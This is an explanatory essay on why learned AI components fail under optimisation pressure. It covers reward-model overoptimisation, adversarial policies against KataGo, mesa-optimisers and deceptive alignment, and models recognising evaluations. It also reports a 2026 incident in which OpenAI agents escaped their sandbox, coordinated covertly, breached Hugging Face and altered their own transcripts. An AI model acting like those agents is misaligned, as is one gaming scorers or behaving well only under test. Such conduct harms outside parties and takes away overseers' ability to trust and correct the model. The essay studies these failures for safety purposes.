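This objection is less serious for the shop owner, since she has written down what counts as a correct refund. She would struggle instead to describe the messages customers will send. ARC is willing to learn about the world from samples, on the grounds that nothing has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training has optimised a network's settings to look good to them. That reasoning doesn't hold for some of her customers, who word their messages to get money they aren't owed.

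## When the rest of the system searches for the component's errors

A customer might try one wording after another until the agent gives her a refund she isn't owed. She is searching for the agent's errors, and software can do the same without anyone intending it. For example, a planner might have a learned component score a thousand possible actions, then carry out the one with the highest score. An action can score highly because it is good or because the component overrates it, so the planner tends to choose actions that the component overrates. This is *optimisation pressure*, which means selecting inputs or plans because a component scores them highly, and so also selecting for the component's errors.

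A low average error gives little protection, because the average covers all thousand actions and the planner carries out only one. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, an effect now known as Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant give the mild example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but a team chosen this way will be worse than its height suggests.

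### The best of a thousand options

Suppose that all the options are equally good, with a true value of 0, and that the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks an option at random, its score is right on average. If it picks the highest score, that score consists entirely of error. An error above 3 affects only about 1 option in 740, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 options has such an error is

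1 − (1 − 1/740)^1000 ≈ 74 per cent

On average, the chosen option is overrated by about 1.5 among 10 options, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. The figure grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for *n* options, and reaches about 4.9 among a million.

The planner loses nothing here except an accurate forecast, since every option was equally good. Now let the true values vary too, along a bell curve of their own that is independent of the errors. In that case, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed, and with both averages at 0,

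expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, half of a high score is, on average, true value. The best of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. The planner still benefits from considering more options, and an owner who knows the variances can correct the forecast by halving it.

A correction can sometimes improve the choice as well. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a score that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, while true values have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 10.7 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.7, and a score of −9.2 means 0.8, so the option with the lower score is better. But the owner can make this correction only if she knows how the scorer errs.

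Rare, very large errors change the result completely. Suppose that 1 option in 1,000 is overrated, by amounts so large and varied that the true values hardly affect which option scores highest. The other errors still follow the bell curve.

| Options considered | Overrating if all options are equally good | True value of the choice, bell-curve errors | True value of the choice, with rare gross errors |
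|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When the scorer makes gross errors, more searching helps at first and then does harm. Among 10,000 options, at least one is almost certainly grossly overrated, and the planner picks it and does no better than choosing at random. Someone who tested the scorer on 100 random options would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no gross error.

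*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for errors that are independent of the true values and *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the average true value of the options that qualify falls back to the average of all options as the planner demands ever higher scores. If the errors instead have very light tails, as on a bell curve, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the qualifying options rises without limit. The results differ because an extreme score is easiest to reach through one huge error when the errors are heavy-tailed, but usually takes both a good option and a lucky error when they are light-tailed.

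Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on the true values. In one of the paper's examples, the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from mediocre options, because large errors are more common than excellent options.

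### An agent that exploited its world model

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a simple version of the video game Doom, where the player dodges fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. They trained a network on the recordings to predict what would happen next, trained an agent entirely inside those predictions, and then put the agent in the real game.

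When the predictions contained little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, where random play lasted about 210. The agent had found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed. Those movements did not have these effects in the real game. The network had predicted the game well enough during random play, but random play almost never included the movements that exposed its errors.

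Ha and Schmidhuber then raised the temperature, which made the predictions more random, so that the agent could no longer rely on a particular flaw. At their best setting, it survived for 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one. Raising the temperature further worsened its results in the real game, and the researchers needed the real game to find the best setting.

Later systems have used learned world models much more successfully. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It trains on predicted sequences of only about 15 steps, each starting from a situation the agent has actually encountered, and it keeps retraining the world model on the agent's new experience. An error therefore has few steps in which to grow, and if the agent exploits one,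 the next round of real experience will probably expose it. This way of correcting errors requires that the agent can make mistakes without serious harm, as it can in Minecraft.

### Language models trained against a scorer

Developers apply optimisation pressure whenever they train a language model to produce answers that a *reward model*, a learned scorer of answers, rates highly. Measuring the damage takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion settings and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion settings on those labels, and selected answers that the smaller models scored highly.

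One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score of that answer closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises to a peak at d = α/2β, then falls, returning to its starting value at twice that distance. If the score peaked when selecting the best of 100 answers, it would be back to its starting value when selecting the best of about five million. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

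Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall in the gold score. The smaller reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, so developers who watched only the score they were optimising would have seen steady progress. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

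Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because the true value would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better in its training examples, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for high scores then favors answers so long that the relation no longer holds. The system has caused its own distribution shift, so a reward model that passed every test on ordinary answers can still fail on the selected ones.

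Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 answers from a language model scores that roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for text with very high scores found only modest ones. They concluded that the errors probably had light tails and that the fall in experiments like Gao's probably came from dependence between errors and true values. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out rare gross errors.

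Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to give long answers didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

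More training data raises the score that selection can reach, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion settings and up to 300,000 comparisons, and selected from as many as 8,192 answers. For each reward model, they measured the gold score at the point where further selection stopped helping. This score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicted. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain.

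The data don't establish the exact formula, because the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. But growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted far worse in every setting. Aouad and colleagues also concluded that the permitted distance from the original model, measured by d², should grow only with the logarithm of the relevant data. Like Gao, they used a model in place of people, so neither experiment measures the gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want.

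### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether a component that is far better than people at its task has few errors left to exploit. The best Go programs learn by playing millions of games against themselves, and an opponent in Go is always looking for mistakes.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary against a fixed copy of it. When choosing a move, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

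The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then fail to defend it when the whole ring was about to be captured. The new adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

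Amateurs can easily beat this adversary. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges a kind of position that rarely comes up in normal play. Strong human players learned to use the same trick, and it worked on other leading programs too. KataGo beats any human in normal play, so a tester who judged it by its results against professionals would have had no reason to expect these losses.

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this and two other defences. In each result below, the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

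| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions that people had collected | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42 per cent |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78 per cent |

All three adversaries won with variations of the same ring trick. People could hardly tell the variations apart, but a program that had learned to counter one often failed against the next. After nine rounds, the defended program almost always beat every earlier adversary but still often lost to the latest one.

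The defences did make attacks require more computing. One adversary trained from an early version with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but a later version of it won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all attacks. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

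### Loads that nobody chooses, and locks

Engineers can usually calculate with average rates because nothing searches for the loads that would break a part. A bridge has to withstand gales, but the gusts that hit it don't depend on which bolt is weakest, so an engineer can measure how often strong gusts occur and add a margin.

Security is the exception. A four-digit bicycle lock opens for one random guess in 10,000, which would be an excellent failure rate for most parts. But a thief who tries every combination at two seconds each will open it within six hours. Lock makers therefore design for how long a search takes rather than for the share of random guesses that succeed.

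*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI developers need to think more like lock makers. Making a system useful is enough when failures are accidents. When something powerful is searching for flaws, fixing one is enough only if the search won't find a similar one. The post gives the example of prisoners who work in an office building. Guards who start watching one block may get better office work, but the prison is no more secure, because the prisoners can dig their tunnel in another block. The post argues that partial insight into a network could likewise make a system more useful without making it more secure. It is mainly about AI systems that might themselves become the adversary, which is a separate problem from a planner that exploits errors without any adversarial aim.

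In the comments, someone replied that developers should try not to create powerful adversarial search, since security against it is so hard. Developers could limit what they build, or increase capabilities in small steps and use each system to help make the next one safe. On this view, they need very low failure rates, because a random failure might turn into an adversary that is hard to stop, but they don't need components that can withstand a strong adversary from the start.

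The reply is sound for searches that the developer controls. If the shop has a learned scorer choose among ten drafts, the owner can keep the number at ten, but she can't limit how many phrasings her customers try. Suppose an odd phrase makes the agent pay out $1,200 by mistake, and one ordinary message in a million contains it. With 730,000 requests a year, she would expect fewer than one such payment a year, which meets her requirement. But if one customer discovers the phrase and posts it online, she could have fifty in a day. Her measured failure rate applies only while customers aren't choosing their words to trigger the error.

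### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to stop before the search does harm. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common precaution, worked much like stopping the training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that behaviour, though they warned that this might depend on the details of their training. Developers cannot use the score they are optimising to decide when to stop, so they need occasional checks against the truth, such as a clerk's review of the answers the system selects.

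Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if errors have heavy tails. A model can then get an enormous average score by producing a hugely overrated answer on very rare occasions, while hardly differing from the original. Capping the score prevents this but may hide differences that matter. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would get the same reward for a huge loss as for a large one.

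Demski and Garrabrant discuss a more careful limit called *quantilisation*. The designer chooses a source of options whose average error is known to be small, such as actions that experienced clerks have taken. The system scores them and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If the average error in the source is at most *c*, then

expected overestimate ≤ c / f

In the worst case, all the error falls on the options in the top fraction. In the earlier example with gross errors, 1 option in 1,000 was grossly overrated. A random pick from the top 10 per cent is grossly overrated 1 time in 100 and has an average true value of about 1.2. A random pick from the top 1 per cent is grossly overrated 1 time in 10 and has an average true value of about 1.7. Both averages are higher than the 0.8 from taking the highest-rated of 1,000 options.

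The method needs a trusted source and a good estimate of its error, and Demski and Garrabrant say little is known about where to get either. The owner will also be tempted to keep lowering *f*, because the results seem to improve until, perhaps suddenly, they fail. A system that works this way also has no particular reason to build the same restraint into any system it designs.

### Penalising uncertainty and using several scorers

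Limiting the search also rules out good options. A designer can instead subtract a penalty from the score wherever the component is uncertain, so that the planner avoids unfamiliar options but searches freely among the rest. Yu and colleagues did this for learned world models in *MOPO* (2020), with agents that could learn only from old recordings. For language models, Huang and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n can get worse as *n* grows, and gave a cautious alternative whose guarantee doesn't weaken with more answers.

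A penalty works only if the component is uncertain where it is wrong, and KataGo's confidence in its rings stayed high until it lost them. Removing one component's errors may also expose another's. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims et al., 2024) replaced the learned world model with a perfect one, and existing methods of this kind still failed. The agents' predicted sequences ended in situations that the recordings didn't cover, and a second learned component badly overestimated the future rewards from those situations.

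Designers often train several scorers and either use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty or take the lowest score. As with voting, this helps less when the scorers share errors, and a search will find the options that all of them overrate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models and found that they reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes made the same mistake.

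### Retraining on the errors found

Developers can also let the search find errors and then retrain the component to correct them. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on a network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. The researchers trained an attacker to fool the network, then retrained the network on the attacker's successes. The attack's success rate fell from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, while the network's accuracy on ordinary cases fell from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. A new attacker trained against the retrained network found a different main weakness.

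The Go results show the same pattern, so a failed repeat of an old attack is weak evidence that a component is secure. A better test is to train a new attacker against the repaired component and record how much computing it needs to succeed. If that amount rises with each round of repairs, the repairs are helping, even if attacks never stop working.

Retraining suits reward models better, because the search comes from the developers' own training process, which they can pause. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh human judgements and retraining the reward model several times during training should raise the final gold score, assuming each new reward model is as good as the last. Retraining wouldn't remove the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise, and it also requires someone to recognise each error.

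## When the component may have goals of its own

A planner, a customer or an attacker searches for a component's errors from outside. A learned component might also search for plans itself, to achieve a result that could differ from the one its developers intended. It would then be a goal-directed system inside a larger one, and it might behave well in trials only because it was being tested.

### How training could produce a search

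*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a thing's purpose from any goal it pursues. Its example is a bottle cap, which a designer shaped to keep water in a bottle but which doesn't itself compare ways of doing so. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score highly on an objective it represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for network settings that score well. If training produces a network that also runs such a search, the network is a *mesa-optimiser*.

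Developers choose the training objective but not the network's own objective, which only has to lead to good scores on the training cases. The paper's analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. But people care about other things, such as food and company, and some decide not to have children.

Training could instead produce a large set of habits with no search at all. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when a search would be more useful. The total effort that goes into getting each situation right is

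(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here *P* is the selection effort available in training, and *N* is the number of situations that each need a different response. The network applies effort *x* to each situation as it runs, and producing such a network takes *f(x)* of the training effort. The rest of the training effort is spread over all *N* situations, while the network's own search is entirely for the situation it is in.

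Suppose *P* is 1,000 units of effort, and a network that applies 10 units by searching takes 500 units to produce. With 10 situations, a network that relies only on habits gets 100 units per situation, and one that searches gets 60. With 1,000 situations, the first gets 1 unit and the second gets 10.5. Search is better when there are more than 50 situations. The model leaves out much, as the paper acknowledges, but it gives a reason to expect search in systems that handle many kinds of requests.

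The network's objective can then differ from the intended one without affecting its training score. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would get the same score. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second agent would go to the chair. It would still be good at getting through mazes after the distribution shift, which makes this kind of failure more worrying than simply performing badly in unfamiliar conditions.

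Better knowledge can also make such a component behave worse. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until someone improves its world model and so corrects that prediction. An engineer who tested only the new world model would see more accurate predictions and miss the worse behaviour.

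In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues did not think any existing system had produced a dangerous mesa-optimiser. They also pointed out that researchers would struggle to tell whether a network was one, because networks are difficult to interpret and "optimiser" has no precise general definition.

### Parts that work against each other

In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), part of *Embedded Agency* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant ask what happens when the parts of one agent have different aims. They imagine an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easiest to improve its apparent results by fooling the first.

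A design has *robustness to relative scale* if it doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks, for example, lack it. One network produces fake pictures and another learns to spot them. If either becomes too good, the other no longer gets a useful signal to learn from, and training can fail. The shop would have a similar weakness if the supplier upgraded the language model while the owner kept an old assessor to forecast its errors, because the assessor's good record would come from a weaker model with different mistakes.

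Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that builds houses and creates a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. The sub-agent needs a narrower goal than the whole agent, or it would have to solve the whole problem again. But it should want stairs only as part of a house. Designers need to ask a part to do a task without accidentally asking it to convince the rest of the system that the task is done.

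Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this assumes the parts have long-term goals. When he writes a post, he aims to write a good one without thinking about his wider goals, but he doesn't go so far as to recheck every word. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions or a preference for normal strategies. The objection works well for parts that people design. The refund agent's third step, for instance, can end as soon as it finds an order number. Demski and Garrabrant themselves thought such parts might not be very difficult to align. They worried more about parts that a search produces, and nobody chooses the limits on those.

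Garrabrant called the more elaborate story, in which the part that forms beliefs takes control, "pretty unrealistic". He thought an agent was much more likely to go off in a random direction.

### What clean trials leave open

Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of how good behaviour could last only as long as training. A robot moves around a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the trainers can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they will change its objective, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three, so behaving perfectly in training is its best plan.

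The paper calls this *deceptive alignment* and gives three conditions for it. First, the component's objective must extend beyond the next change to its settings, because a component that cares only about the present run has no reason to wait. Second, the component must have some model of what training selects for. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end. The robot meets all three by assumption.

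This possibility limits what the shop owner can learn from a trial. Suppose she thinks her agent is probably good, but that it might have an ordinary fault that causes an error in 1 case in 500, and that there is a 1 per cent chance it behaves well only when it recognises a test. She then runs 1,500 test cases and finds no errors. An agent with the ordinary fault would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time, whereas a good agent and one that recognises the test would always pass.

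| Kind of agent | Probability before the trial | Probability after 1,500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good in all conditions | 90 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Wrong in 1 case in 500 | 9 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Good only when it recognises a test | 1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |

The trial is good evidence against the ordinary fault. It slightly raises the probability of the test-dependent agent, because it almost rules out a rival explanation. A million more clean cases would leave that probability at 1.1 per cent.

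This assumes that the agent recognises every test. If it mistook 1 test in 100 for real use and misbehaved each time, its chance of passing all 1,500 tests would be about 3 in 10 million. But an agent that misbehaved only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it might make that mistake in only 1 test in 100,000. It would then have a 98.5 per cent chance of passing them all.

Demski and Garrabrant give an extreme version of the problem. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some short programs print 1s for an extraordinarily long time before printing a 0. An observer who can't read the code can be certain about a program of a given length only after waiting out the longest such delay among programs of that length. That delay grows faster with program length than any function a computer can calculate, so observation alone can't provide certainty.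 But this is a worst case, and it is little help in estimating how often a trained network will fail.

Some tests would also be too dangerous to run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the most direct way to learn whether a powerful system would seize control is to give it a real opportunity, but a bad result might be irreversible. Testers therefore have to generalise from opportunities they can safely offer, including fake ones. They can safely measure how well the system distinguishes fake opportunities from real ones, but a convincing fake may be hard to make. Nobody can safely test a human candidate for absolute power by granting it, either. The shop owner could test her agent by giving it control of a fake bank account containing $10 million, but she wouldn't risk the shop's real savings on a test.

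### Whether models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham and colleagues, measured this ability directly. The researchers asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a comparison group of people and 50 per cent for guessing.

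That was well above chance but far from reliable. Still, an average like this doesn't show how many cases a model can identify with near certainty, which would matter most for a component that waited for a safe moment.

There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

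Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate could be higher, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

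AI systems don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation and did serious damage while trying to pass it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected.

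OpenAI allowed two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

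One agent's discovery or bad decision could reach all the others through the message board, which exposed hundreds of separate runs to a common-cause failure. Someone who had tested the agents one at a time could have badly underestimated this risk.

The failure was mostly reward-driven. Agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that they had exploited a program. Some of the tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it.

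METR found, however, that the agents had worked out the answers within hours of setting up the board, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to find the answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores. An observer who knew the real scoring rule, and assumed that the agents would do whatever raised their scores, would have expected them to stop once they had the answers. To predict the attack, the observer would also have needed to know what the agents believed about the rule.

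Reward doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour either. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

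People had predicted parts of this. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that a misaligned system might exploit flaws in the software it runs on, although they had in mind a system trying to avoid modification. OpenAI had known for about a decade that agents could exploit a scoring rule, as when one learned to collect targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour itself emerged more than two months before the breach. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's observation was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

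*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that even a specialist with access to the early reports got wrong about the attack before she joined the investigation. Cotra had expected a few agents, little real communication and an attempt to steal answers. She was also surprised by how readily the agents helped one another and by their efforts to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but the changes also affected the evidence people later used.

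The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover such questions.

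When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the conditions, and finding no compromises under the ChatGPT conditions would have been poor evidence about what would happen under the July conditions.

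### Other unsanctioned actions in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues, among others, had warned that such actions were possible but had not given a rate. The agent might overstep at random in about 1 run in 12, or a few situations might nearly always provoke it. Running the same tasks again would help to show which explanation is right.

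In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In August OpenAI had said it was developing training to keep models within their original task and permissions, even when they discovered new tools or exposed credentials. The reported failure could mean that the model oversteps to finish its task or that it loses track of its instructions, and these would call for different remedies.

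### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is systematic. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and used a standard formula to divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose a customer is owed $50. One agent always pays $60, and another pays $40 half the time and $60 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1. Their main measure applies the same idea to probabilities instead of dollar amounts.

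The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could mean that harder tasks need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were noticeably less consistent.

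Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

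Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They said this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they warned that bias could dominate where the training objective was wrong.

Critics objected mainly to the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning, and that no result from its experiments would justify predictions about future alignment. A commenter on the same post added that the share of error due to variance has little to do with whether a system reasons coherently. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, something unrelated to the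 models could explain the results. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

The objection to the definition is reasonable, because error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, and that share can rise even when variance falls. Suppose an old agent has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a new one has 5 and 15. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent. Hägele and colleagues note that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher incoherence score, but the word "incoherent" makes this easy to forget. The measure would also miss a deceptively aligned component that answered every test question correctly, because there would be no errors to divide into bias and variance.

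The July incident only partly fits the paper's forecast. Hundreds of agents pursued one unintended aim for days, although the paper would lead us to expect inconsistent failures on tasks as long and difficult as theirs. But they did so largely through reward hacking, which the paper had identified as important. They also obstructed one another's work and spent enormous effort on something that could not raise their scores.

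### Whether known aims make a component easier to predict

The one advantage of an inconsistent component is that its errors can cancel out. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. If the agent that pays either $40 or $60 calculated each refund 25 times and paid the average, its squared error would fall from 100 to about 4. The agent that always pays $60 would still be wrong by $10. The agent has to do the averaging before it pays, though, because the shop can send each refund only once.

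The consistent agent is easier to correct if the owner knows what it does, because she can subtract $10 from every refund. If she knows its aim, she may also be able to predict its behaviour in new conditions, as the passenger on the way to the airport could. If she learns that her agent aims for high customer ratings instead of correct refunds, she can expect it to overpay customers who threaten to leave a bad review, whether they bought a kettle or a sofa. She can then send those cases to a clerk. She could not make that prediction about furniture from an error rate measured on kitchen goods.

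But she would need good evidence of the agent's aim, and its record may fit several aims. The agent in the maze would have behaved the same way in training whether it was heading for doors or for red things. She would also need to know what the agent believes and what it can do. Knowing that the agents in July wanted to pass their evaluation would not have been enough to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

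Consistency makes a component harder to predict when its aim is unknown. An inconsistent component's errors appear in an ordinary trial about as often as they will in similar use. But a component that consistently pursues a hidden aim can behave well throughout the trial and then fail when failure would do the most damage. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this possibility with the average errors that machine learning usually tries to reduce.

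The refund agent could have both kinds of error. The owner can measure the inconsistent errors by giving the agent the same requests several times. To find out whether it has learned to please customers at the shop's expense, she could include threats of bad reviews in her tests, but she would have to think of that first. The supplier could help by telling her what it rewarded during training.

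## Building a system that needs less from its learned component

The shop owner has been trying to find out whether her agent will make a large wrong payment more than once in 730,000 requests. She could instead change the shop's systems so that a mistake by the agent is no longer enough to cause such a payment. Engineers have long designed systems this way when they couldn't be sure a part was reliable.

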